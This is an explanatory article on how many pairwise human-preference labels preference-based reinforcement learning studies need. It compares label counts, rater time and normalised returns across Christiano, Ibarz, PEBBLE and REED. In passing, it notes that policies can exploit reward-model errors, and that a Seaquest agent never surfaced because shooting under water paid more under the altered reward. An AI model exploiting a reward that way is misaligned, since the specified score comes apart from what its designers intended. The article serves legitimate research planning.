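# How many pairwise labels a small reward-modelling study needs

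## What does a study count when it reports its number of labels?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. A reward function, which is a formula a programmer writes for the task, gives the agent points at each step, and training adjusts the agent's policy, the network that picks its actions, so that it collects more points. This fails when nobody can write the formula. People can easily recognise a backflip by a simulated robot, for example, but it is hard to define a good backflip as a function of joint angles and velocities. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses human comparisons instead. A rater watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to score behaviour, and the policy trains on those scores.

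One such choice is a pairwise label. Labelling takes people's time, while simulated experience is easy to generate, so papers in this field usually report how many labels they used. A researcher planning a small study will find totals such as 700 for a simulated robot in one paper and 6,800 for an Atari game in another. These totals are less comparable than they look. Following a single comparison through the system helps show why.

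### One comparison from start to finish

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the procedure to simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and most later work builds on their version. Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts in the simulator and produces episodes. The system cuts pairs of segments from those episodes, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a rater. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the answers so far, and the updated model then scores the policy's behaviour.

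A rater might compare two clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in which the left clip shows it travelling right and the right clip shows it toppling backwards. The instructions told contractors to look first at whether the robot's centre moves to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker, so the rater presses the left arrow key. This adds one entry to the database, containing both segments and a pair of weights $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$, which here are (1, 0). The up key would have recorded a tie, with weights (0.5, 0.5), and the down key, which means "can't tell", would have added no entry.

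The reward model gives a score to every moment of a segment. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the two sums. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, turns these sums into a probability that the rater prefers segment 1:

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

This is a logistic function of the difference in summed score, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. Fitting means choosing the network's parameters to make the cross-entropy loss small, summed over all entries in the database:

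$$\text{loss} = -\left[\mu_1 \ln P + \mu_2 \ln (1-P)\right]$$

Suppose the left clip's scores sum to 2.0 and the right clip's to 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so $P = 1/(1+e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$. If the rater chooses left, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the rater chooses right, the loss is $-\ln 0.31 \approx 1.17$, and training pushes the two sums towards each other and eventually past each other. A tie gives a loss of 0.77, the average of those two losses. The loss for a tie is lowest when the sums are equal, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

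A single wrong key press on an obvious pair could produce a very large loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) make the same assumption in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* and replace $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$. In the example, 0.69 becomes 0.67. The probability of any answer can no longer drop below 0.05, so the loss on a single label can't exceed about 3.

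The formula uses only the difference between the sums. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing when the clips are of equal length, so comparisons cannot fix the zero point, and both teams normalise the scores before the policy trains on them. A label also records which clip the rater preferred, but not by how much. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, 10 points against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100, and the model can learn the difference only if it happens to meet pairs that link the two through intermediate values. People also don't simply add up reward when they choose. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that the states in which segments start and end influence people's choices independently of the reward collected in between. A rater may well mark down a clip that ends with the robot about to fall, though it has lost no reward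 yet.

### Held-out accuracy and return

A study can measure success at two points in this chain. One measure, held-out accuracy, tests only the reward model. The researcher keeps some labelled pairs out of training and counts how often the model gives the higher sum to the side the label favours. If it does this for 170 of 200 pairs, held-out accuracy is 85%. Ties have no favoured side, so a study has to drop them from this count or set a rule for them. Where raters disagree, even the best possible model falls short of 100%.

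Return is the total true reward that the trained policy collects in an episode, so measuring it requires a task whose true reward is known. The reward model's scores cannot replace the true reward, because the policy was trained to raise those scores and can do so by exploiting the model's errors as well as by behaving better. Researchers therefore choose tasks that already have a reward function, hide it from the agent during training, and use it for the evaluation. To keep the reward hidden, Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score on the Atari screen and removed the rule that ends an episode when a robot falls over, since an early ending would have given the agent a hint about the goal. The backflip has no reward function, so they could only show videos of it.

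Raw returns differ in scale from task to task, so many papers divide by the return of a policy trained directly on the true reward. Two versions of this normalised return are common. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, take the ratio at convergence, and for robotic manipulation tasks they use the success rate. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, average the ratio over the whole of training. If the reference policy earns 300, 600, 900 and 900 at four checkpoints, and the policy trained on labels earns 60, 300, 720 and 900, the ratios are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The normalised return is then 1.0 at the end of training but 0.63 averaged over training. Both numbers describe the same run, so a reader who compares one paper's final figure with another's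 average could mistake a difference in calculation for an effect of the labels.

### Labels that come from a program

When the reward function is known, a study can also replace human raters with a simulated labeller, a program that adds up the true reward in each segment and compares the totals. The agent still receives only the program's answers, not the reward. Simulated labels are instant and free, which is why Christiano and colleagues could average five robot runs per condition with them but had only one run per task with human labels.

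The plain version, usually called an oracle, always names the segment with more reward. Lee and colleagues add five variants, each with one human failing:

- one draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that close pairs often come out the wrong way round;
- one flips 10% of its answers;
- one skips a pair when neither segment earns enough reward;
- one declares a tie when the two sums are close;
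- one is short-sighted and discounts earlier steps by a factor of 0.9 per step, which leaves the first step of a 50-step segment with less than 1% of the weight of the last.

Lee and colleagues set the thresholds for skipping and for ties at a tenth of the current policy's average reward per segment, so the thresholds rise as the policy improves. A gap in reward that counts as a clear preference early in training can count as a tie later.

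Even oracles differ slightly in how they label ties. When both clips in an Atari game earned no points, which is common in games that rarely give them, the oracle of Christiano and colleagues returned a tie. The oracle in *B-Pref*, as defined, always labels the same side as preferred when two clips tie exactly. This hardly matters on tasks that give reward at every step, but on a sparse game it would fill the training set with arbitrary labels.

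### Why two studies with 700 labels can differ

A comparison of two whole episodes usually carries more information than a comparison of two short segments, but it takes longer. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Raters spent much of their time on very short clips working out what was happening. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length, and the team tried to use the shortest clips for which this held. They also compared their counts with those from earlier work by Akrour and colleagues, who had asked for preferences over whole trajectories. The newer experiments used about 100 times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time.

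When a study compares whole episodes, a modest number of recordings can yield a great many pairs. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 unique preferences over trajectories from a simulated labeller. This is exactly the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form (324 × 323 / 2), so the labels probably come from comparing a few hundred recordings in every combination. Such labels overlap heavily, because once an error-free labeller has put A above B and B above C, its answer on A against C adds no information. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much rater time a reward model needs, or to how 52,326 pairs of fresh segments would behave.

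Ties and skipped pairs also make the count harder to interpret. Both Atari studies keep ties as half-and-half labels and discard incomparable pairs. Christiano and colleagues consider ties informative as long as they are not too common, but Ibarz and colleagues found that ties made up a high proportion of the data in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where most short clips contain no reward. If 40% of labels are ties, no model can bring the average loss below 0.4 × 0.69 ≈ 0.28, and only the other 60% of labels show which clip was better.

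Christiano and colleagues refer to both 700 "queries" to a rater and 700 "labels", so it is unclear whether the total includes skipped pairs, which the rater marked "can't tell". This could matter on some tasks. For the pendulum, they warned raters to expect many ties and many "can't tells". In Lee and colleagues' published algorithm, a skipped pair uses one query from the budget. For planning, it is safer to count every comparison shown to the rater, because skipped pairs take time too.

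Studies also differ in when they collect labels. A study can collect them all before training, from a fixed set of episodes, or throughout training, so that they cover new behaviour as the policy changes. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy at the start, then gradually lowered the labelling rate, which reached half its initial value after two million steps. When they collected all the labels at the start instead, the results were poor. For Atari, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a run with 5,500 labels it was using little more than half of them.

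Ibarz and colleagues kept every label. In some of their experiments they also added automatic labels, by pairing clips of the agent before it was trained on reward with clips from an expert's demonstration and marking the expert's clip as better. They added 1,000 of these to the first 500 labels from raters. The paper's total of 6,800 excludes the automatic labels, which is reasonable because they took no rater time beyond the demonstrations, but the reward model had 7,800 labelled pairs to learn from. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed raters those on which an ensemble of three networks disagreed most, whereas Ibarz and colleagues picked pairs at random.

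Not every label is used for training. Each of the three networks in Christiano and colleagues' ensemble trains on a sample drawn with replacement from the database, with as many draws as there are labels, while a fraction 1/e of the data, about 37%, serves as that network's validation set. This matches the fraction that such sampling leaves out, since $n$ draws from $n$ items miss any given item with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, which approaches 1/e. With 700 labels, each network therefore trains on about 442 distinct pairs and leaves about 258 for validation. The ensemble as a whole uses more of the labels, because only about 5% of pairs are missing from all three samples if the samples are independent. Ibarz and colleagues hold out the same fraction but train a single network, so about 2,500 of their 6,800 labels are never used for fitting, which leaves about 4,300.

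These validation pairs are not a clean test set either, because both teams used them to adjust regularisation, the penalty that keeps a network from memorising its training data. Accuracy on pairs used for tuning tends to overstate how well the model performs on new ones. To report held-out accuracy, a study needs further pairs that are not used for training or tuning; Tien and colleagues report training, validation and test accuracy separately. If a study sets aside 100 of 700 labels for testing, and then 1/e of the remainder for validation, about 380 are left to train a single network.

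### From labels to hours

Rater time is often a fairer unit than the label. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds to answer the average query. Ibarz and colleagues convert labels to hours at 750 an hour, or 4.8 seconds each. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 20 people with no prior knowledge of the tasks had half an hour each to compare clips and made 8.7 comparisons a minute, or about 7 seconds each. This slower rate may be more realistic for a small study with volunteers.

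All three figures are for clips of one to two seconds. For two longer episodes watched one after the other, say 10 to 15 seconds each, 30 seconds is a reasonable round number, though it is illustrative, not measured.

| Material compared | Seconds per label | Labels per hour | Time for 700 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of 1–2 s, Christiano and colleagues | 3–5 | 720–1,200 | 35–58 min |
| Clips of 1.7 s, Ibarz and colleagues | 4.8 | 750 | 56 min |
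| Clips of 1–2 s, White and colleagues | 6.9 | 522 | 80 min |
| Longer episodes (illustration) | 30 | 120 | 5 h 50 min |

Judging text takes even longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how individuals judge language-model conversations, each judgement took 56 to 57 seconds on average, excluding long pauses. At that pace, 700 judgements would take about 11 hours.

Judging time also excludes the time raters spend waiting. When labels are collected during training, the rater has to be available whenever a new batch is ready. In the Hopper experiment of *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, labelling took about 5 minutes, but each annotator was needed for about 20 because the agent had to train between batches. Ibarz and colleagues had contractors label a batch roughly every six hours, once every 12 iterations of a 500-iteration run. At that rate, a full run takes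 about 250 hours, or ten days, and includes about nine hours of labelling.

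## How many labels did the first deep reinforcement learning experiments use?

To find out how few labels a task needs, a researcher has to train several times at each of several label budgets and compare the returns. The curves in the two early papers come almost entirely from simulated labellers. Both teams also tried human labels, which did about as well as simulated ones or somewhat worse on most tasks.

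### Eight simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues trained with 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated labels on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five tasks a robot has to travel, in one an arm has to reach a target, and in two a cart has to balance a pendulum or a double pendulum. The team averaged five runs for each curve and compared the results with ordinary training on the true reward.

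With 700 labels, average returns on all eight tasks nearly matched those from training on the true reward, but training was less stable and varied more. With 1,400 labels, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The paper presents these results only as plotted curves, so "nearly" doesn't correspond to an exact normalised return.

These tasks were favourable for reward learning. The reward model received numbers such as positions and velocities instead of images, and every true reward was a simple formula in those numbers, with no term more complicated than a square or a product of two of them. A network with two layers of 64 units was enough. The team also simplified the rewards by removing a penalty for large torques at the joints, because a rater can't see torque in a video. The 700 figure therefore applies to goals that are visible in a clip.

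Surprisingly, a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons worked better than the reward that generated them. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was "slightly better shaped", meaning that it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward. The reward model learns only from comparisons of whole clips, so it can reward anything that tends to occur in good clips, such as a crouch before a leap. The policy then gets some reward for crouching before it has learned to leap.

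One reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues for the NIPS 2017 conference found the shaping explanation unsatisfying. The reviewer argued that the labels contain only part of the information in the true reward, so training on them should do strictly worse. That would follow if training always found the best policy for a given reward, but in practice it often gets stuck, and a less informative signal can still be easier to learn from. A public code repository, *Reproduction of OpenAI and DeepMind's Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, offers a little independent support for the shaping explanation. Its documentation describes a reward model trained on simulated labels for Pong, a table-tennis game that gives points only for winning a rally. Based on an impression from watching a graph rather than a measurement, the model seemed to give a small reward whenever the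 agent hit the ball.

Some of the advantage at 1,400 labels could also come from a difference in training settings. Christiano and colleagues added a bonus for varied actions when the policy trained on the learned reward, to keep it exploring while that reward changed. The runs on the true reward apparently kept the standard settings. A planner should therefore take the result to mean that 1,400 labels were enough to match the true reward, and not count on beating it.

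A further experiment tested whether more informative labels would help. The team kept the budget at 700 labels but replaced each comparison with the exact total reward of a clip. The reward models trained on comparisons worked much better, even though an exact total contains much more information than a choice between two clips. This was probably because the size of the rewards varied a great deal, which made the totals hard to fit. With clips shortened to a single time step, the team would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

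### Behaviours with no reward function

Christiano and colleagues also trained three behaviours for which no reward function existed, and gave the labels themselves:

| Behaviour | Queries | Outcome, judged from video |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper does backflips | 900 | Flips consistently, lands upright and repeats |
| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, moves forward on one leg | 800 | Learns the behaviour |
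| A car in the racing game Enduro stays level with other cars | about 1,300 | Stays almost exactly level for much of the episode, but changes in the background confuse it |

Each of the two robot behaviours took less than an hour of labelling. In that time, the backflip policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). If each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, as in the other robot experiments, 900 pairs contain 45 minutes of footage, about 1% of that experience. The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand. The formula worked, but they thought the resulting flip was much less elegant than the one trained from labels.

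These counts are weaker evidence than the curves for the eight robot tasks, because the people who chose each behaviour also labelled the clips and judged the videos, and they reported only one budget per behaviour. The 900 queries were enough for raters who knew exactly what they wanted. Fewer might also have been enough, and a rater less sure of the goal might need more.

The code repository describes a repeat of the Enduro experiment that may help explain why so few labels could be enough for a task with images. It used human labels and a version of the game with a time limit, so that the weather stayed the same. The rater took about an hour to provide the first 500 labels and continued labelling during another hour of policy training. By the end, the labels covered nearly every position the car could take on the track, so the documentation raises the possibility that the network had mostly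 memorised examples. The images contain thousands of pixels, but the goal depends mainly on where the car is relative to the others.

### Seven Atari games

The paper's main text gives misleading label budgets for Atari. It compares 5,500 human labels with 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated ones, but those simulated figures are the robot budgets, apparently carried over from the earlier passage. The same section later discusses results with 3,300 simulated labels, and a caption elsewhere gives 5,500 for another set of simulated runs. A later comparison by Ibarz and colleagues also lists the Atari scores under 3,300 and 5,500 labels, so those two figures are the ones to use.

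Each simulated curve is an average of three runs, and the results differed widely between games:

- On Pong and BeamRider, a game of shooting enemy ships, 3,300 labels were enough to match or come close to ordinary training.
- On Seaquest, in which a submarine shoots fish and rescues divers, and Qbert, in which a character recolours blocks by jumping on them, the policy eventually came near the level of ordinary training but learned more slowly.
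- On Space Invaders it never matched ordinary training, though it often passed the first level.
- On Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of blocks, it also fell short. It scored 20, or 50 "with enough labels". Ibarz and colleagues list 20 for both 3,300 and 5,500 labels, so the 50 presumably took a larger budget.
- On Enduro it scored zero at both budgets. The agent can score only by passing other cars, and random driving rarely achieves that, so ordinary training struggled as well.

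Increasing the number of labels from 3,300 to 5,500 made less difference than one might expect, perhaps partly because the reward model used only the latest 3,000 under either budget. The larger budget mainly made those labels more recent.

Cost also influenced how far the team tried to reduce the number of labels. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, worth about $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing for one run cost about $25. Because the two costs were similar, they saw diminishing returns in reducing the number further. The Atari label budgets were therefore affordable, and the team didn't search for the minimum.

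### Nine games, with and without demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues tested more budgets: 1,133, 1,700, 3,400 and 6,800 simulated labels, with three runs of 50 million steps for each. They dropped Space Invaders from the seven games because they had no expert recordings of it, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent has to explore a great deal before it finds any reward.

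All four budgets followed the same schedule, scaled up or down. The largest began with 500 labels and the smallest with 83, and the labelling rate fell as training went on. Under the paper's formula, half of the remaining labels are collected in roughly the first 12 million steps, so a larger budget adds labels mostly while the policy is still weak.

The team ran every budget with and without demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert playing the game. The policy first learned to imitate the recordings and then trained on the learned reward, while continuing to learn from the expert's moves. The effect of extra labels depended heavily on whether these recordings were available:

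| Game | More labels, no demonstrations | More labels, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | High score even at small budgets | High score even at small budgets |
| Enduro | Score rises | Score does not rise |
| BeamRider | Score peaks at a small budget, then falls | Score rises |
| Qbert | Score falls from 3,400 to 6,800 labels | Score rises |
| Breakout, Seaquest | No clear trend | No clear trend |
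| Hero | No benefit | Score rises |
| Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | No progress at any budget | Score rises |

On Qbert, demonstrations plus 1,133 labels, the smallest budget, scored higher than 6,800 labels without demonstrations. They also take less time. The Qbert recordings last about 84 minutes at 15 frames a second, and 1,133 labels take about 91 minutes at 750 an hour, which makes just under three hours in all. At the same rate, 6,800 labels take about nine hours. The recordings for Private Eye last only 12 minutes, the time it takes to give about 150 labels. However, the player was an expert game tester, and a small study may not have access to one.

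Performance often improved significantly with only 20% of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, and half of them worked about as well as the full set. On Enduro, the expert averaged 641 points while agents trained on labels alone scored 1,400 or more, so learning from the expert's moves held the policy back. On Private Eye, labels made the policy worse than pure imitation unless the team also added automatic labels that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's.

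Even with the full budget, demonstrations and automatic labels, agents trained on labels usually scored lower than agents trained with the same algorithm on the true reward. Dividing the first score by the second, using the figures Ibarz and colleagues report, gives a normalised return of 0.79 on BeamRider, between 0.62 and 0.65 on Enduro, Qbert and Montezuma's Revenge, 0.33 on Hero and 0.27 on Breakout. On Pong and Private Eye, the agents trained on labels scored higher.

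Seaquest was the worst case, at 0.04, because of two problems that extra labels of the same kind would have done little to fix. First, the submarine has to surface for air, but the agent never learned to. The experimenters had removed the boundaries between episodes and replaced the end of a game with a small penalty, so an agent that stayed under water could gain more by shooting in the extra time than it lost through the penalty. Second, the comparisons didn't show how many more points the game gives for bringing a full set of divers to the surface than for shooting enemies.

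### How noisy the curves are

Ibarz and colleagues list the scores they obtained without demonstrations beside those of Christiano and colleagues. Christiano's team trained the policy with A3C, which adjusts the policy directly, while Ibarz's team used DQN, which estimates the value of each possible action and picks the best.

| Game | A3C, 3,300 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
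|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

With DQN, doubling the labels lowered the score by about a quarter on both BeamRider and Qbert. The simulated labeller makes no errors, so it is hard to see why more labels would produce a worse reward model. With A3C, the Qbert score more than doubled as the number of labels increased over a similar range. Whether extra labels seem to help or hurt on Qbert therefore depends on the algorithm.

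Chance differences between runs could explain much of this. If the returns of single runs have standard deviation $s$, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.82\,s$$

If the scores of BeamRider runs with the same number of labels had a standard deviation of 1,200 points, about a third of the average score, the 1,000-point drop would be only about one standard error. If the runs differed half as much, it would be about two, which is still weak evidence when a reader is looking through six games for anything unusual. The drop may not be pure chance, since Ibarz and colleagues describe a peak at low feedback followed by a decline, but three runs are too few to tell.

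Breakout scores are noisy partly because an agent that digs a tunnel through the wall can send the ball behind it and score many points at once. The agent discovers this in some runs but not others, so the average of the three runs depends heavily on how many include it. The rise from 40 to 100 could be due to the labels or to one or two lucky runs.

The choice of algorithm often mattered more than the number of labels. A3C scored at least two and a half times as much as DQN on BeamRider, while DQN learned Enduro and A3C did not. A label count from one paper may therefore not apply to a study that trains its policy differently, even on the same game.

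### Why some tasks need hundreds of labels and others thousands

The robot and game experiments differ most visibly in what the reward model receives as input. For a robot, the relevant quantities, such as forward speed, are already among the inputs or easy to compute from them. For an Atari game, the input is four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and the network has to learn from the labels which of them matter. Learning from pixels probably requires more labels, but neither team trained the same task from both kinds of input, so its separate effect is unknown.

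Some results suggest that using images as input does not by itself make a task require thousands of labels. Pong needed very little simulated feedback, and staying level with the cars in Enduro took about 1,300 labels. Ibarz and colleagues also tried reward models that reused part of a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. This should have saved many labels if most were needed for learning to process images, but it helped only slightly and on only a few games. This test is weak, because photographs look little like Atari screens.

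The number of labels needed also depends on how often the agent receives reward. A running robot earns reward at every step, so in nearly every pair of clips one is better than the other. In a game with sparse rewards, most pairs are ties. Suppose one clip in 100 contains any reward and the system picks pairs at random. Then 98% of pairs contain no reward, and 6,800 labels give only about 135 comparisons in which reward appears. In the seven games Christiano and colleagues used, ties never made up a large majority of the data, which helps explain why the policy learned something from a few thousand labels in most of the games.

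No number of labels can make up for an agent that never reaches a reward, because none of its clips will contain one. This is probably why agents trained without demonstrations made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many labels were used. Recording an expert solves the problem directly, because the policy starts by imitating someone who does reach the reward, so its clips give the labeller something to prefer. On tasks like these, a researcher should first check whether the untrained or imitating agent ever produces the desired behaviour, even briefly. If it doesn't, an hour of recording demonstrations will probably help more than an hour of extra labelling.

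## How far have later methods reduced the number of labels?

Later methods for simulated robots have reduced the number of labels most on walking and running tasks. With 50 labels, the best of these methods reach scores that PEBBLE, the 2021 method most of them build on, needs between 170 and 900 labels to reach. When a robot arm has to handle objects, the reduction is closer to two- or threefold, and the tasks still require thousands of labels. Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated labellers that make no errors.

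### Exploring first and reusing old experience

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, changed how training starts. An untrained policy moves at random, so the first clips tend to show a robot twitching on the ground, and a choice between two such clips teaches the reward model little. PEBBLE lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone labels anything. During this phase the agent earns a reward that depends only on where it has already been:

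$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s_t$ is the robot's current state and $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest state it has visited. The reward is highest for states far from any the robot has visited, so it learns to move in many different ways. The clips in the first comparisons then differ visibly.

PEBBLE also reuses experience by training its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that stores every step and trains on it repeatedly. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn from the policy's latest behaviour and then discard it. PEBBLE rescores all stored steps whenever the reward model changes, because later labels may change the scores that the model gave them. This takes some computing time but no extra labels.

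With 1,400 simulated labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on three DeepMind Control Suite tasks: running with Cheetah and walking with the two-legged Walker and the four-legged Quadruped. Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the true reward in 2017 with half as many labels, 700, but their tasks and reference policies were different. Lee and colleagues made a fairer comparison by rebuilding the 2017 method with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, and testing it on the same tasks as PEBBLE. With 1,400 or 2,100 labels, it did not match PPO trained on the true reward. Adding the exploration phase to this version improved it on Walker and Quadruped. The team also tested PEBBLE's two changes separately on Quadruped, where rescoring improved performance substantially and exploration improved it further.

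PEBBLE also matched SAC on six tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, but with many more labels. Four of the tasks, such as opening a door, used between 2,500 and 10,000 labels. Opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole used 25,000 or 50,000. At five seconds each, 50,000 labels would take a rater about 70 hours. The team varied the starting and goal positions between episodes, which probably made the reward harder to learn because no single arm position was good in every episode.

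### Four additions to PEBBLE

SURF, RUNE, Meta-Reward-Net and REED each add one idea to PEBBLE.

SURF gets extra training data from unlabelled clips. Metcalf and colleagues, who compared all four methods, describe it as a combination of pseudo-labelling and data augmentation. In pseudo-labelling, the reward model predicts the answer to an unlabelled comparison, and training treats the prediction as a label. Augmentation adds slightly altered copies of existing clips. Both provide more training data without taking more of the raters' time, but a wrong pseudo-label can reinforce the error that produced it.

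RUNE changes where the agent explores. Like most methods in this field, PEBBLE trains an ensemble of three reward networks, and their scores differ most for behaviour that the labels have not yet covered. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add this disagreement to the reward:

$$r_t = \hat{r}_{\text{mean}} + \beta_t\,\hat{r}_{\text{std}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

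Suppose the three networks score one step at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and all score another at 0.5. Both steps have the same average, but only the first earns a bonus, because its scores differ. The bonus leads the agent to try behaviour for which a label would be informative. The bonus's weight $\beta_t$ shrinks during training, so the policy gradually concentrates on the learned reward.

Meta-Reward-Net takes the policy's performance into account when it updates the reward model. Metcalf and colleagues caution that this may let the policy bias the reward that is supposed to guide it, and call for further investigation.

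REED, their own method, trains the reward model to predict how the robot moves, using the experience that the rater never sees. This is most of the agent's experience, since fifty labels on pairs of 50-step clips cover at most 5,000 steps and a Walker run lasts 500,000. One part of the network turns the current state and action into a short list of numbers, called a representation, and a simple layer uses it to predict the representation of the next state. The reward is a linear function of the same list. If two actions lead to similar outcomes, their representations should be similar too, so a label on one also helps to score the other.

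The prediction task has two variants. Distillation REED maximises the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between the predicted and real next states. A network can predict perfectly under this objective by giving every state the same representation, but it then learns nothing. Metcalf and colleagues call this collapse, and it happened often on the Meta-World tasks, where successive observations are very similar. Contrastive REED is more robust because the network has to pick out the true next state from a set of candidates, which it can't do if every state has the same representation.

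### Scores at fixed budgets

Metcalf and colleagues tested all these methods with an error-free simulated labeller. Each number below is a normalised return, averaged over the whole of training and over ten runs:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
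| Walker, walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Quadruped, walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 (unclear) | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.31 or 0.83 |
| Quadruped, walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah, run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Cheetah, run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | collapses | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
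| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | collapses | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | collapses | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | collapses | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The paper gives inconsistent results for contrastive REED on Quadruped at 50 labels. The figure is 0.31 in the main table but 0.83 in the appendix, and the abstract also reports 83%. The main table lists Meta-Reward-Net at 0.83, with the same standard deviation that the appendix gives for contrastive REED, so the two entries in the main table are probably swapped.

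REED's advantage is clearest on the walking and running tasks with 50 labels. The standard deviations across runs are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.09. On Walker, the 0.45 gap between distillation REED and PEBBLE at 50 labels is more than five standard errors of the difference. At 500 labels, the 0.16 gap between contrastive REED and PEBBLE is about two standard errors.

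The comparison may also favour REED somewhat, because Metcalf and colleagues chose REED's settings separately for each task but kept the published settings for the other methods. A study with human raters could hardly do the same, because each trial setting would need its own labels.

### How many labels REED saves

The appendix gives scores at more budgets, which makes it possible to estimate the saving in labels:

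| Task and method | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, PEBBLE | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Walker, distillation REED | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Walker, contrastive REED | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped, PEBBLE | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Quadruped, distillation REED | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Quadruped, contrastive REED | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
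| Cheetah, PEBBLE | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Cheetah, distillation REED | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Cheetah, contrastive REED | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

On Walker, distillation REED scores 0.66 with 50 labels. PEBBLE scores 0.52 with 200 labels and 0.74 with 500. If its score rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels between those two points, PEBBLE would need about 360 labels to match distillation REED at 50. By the same calculation, it would need about 300 to match contrastive REED at 50. On Cheetah, PEBBLE would need about 170 labels to match distillation REED and 200 to match contrastive REED. On Quadruped, it would need about 620 and 930 respectively.

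The number of labels needed therefore falls by a factor of three or four on Cheetah, six or seven on Walker, and twelve or more on Quadruped. Metcalf and colleagues claim that 50 labels perform as well as 500 on all three tasks, which fits Quadruped but overstates the reduction on the other two. These estimates are rough. Contrastive REED scored lower with 100 labels than with 50 on both Quadruped and Cheetah, which is more likely to be noise than harm from the extra labels.

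REED's advantage over PEBBLE also shrinks as the number of labels grows. With 1,000 labels, PEBBLE comes within 0.06 of either REED variant on Walker and Cheetah. On tasks like these, REED helps a great deal when a study is limited to 100 labels but little when it can collect 1,000.

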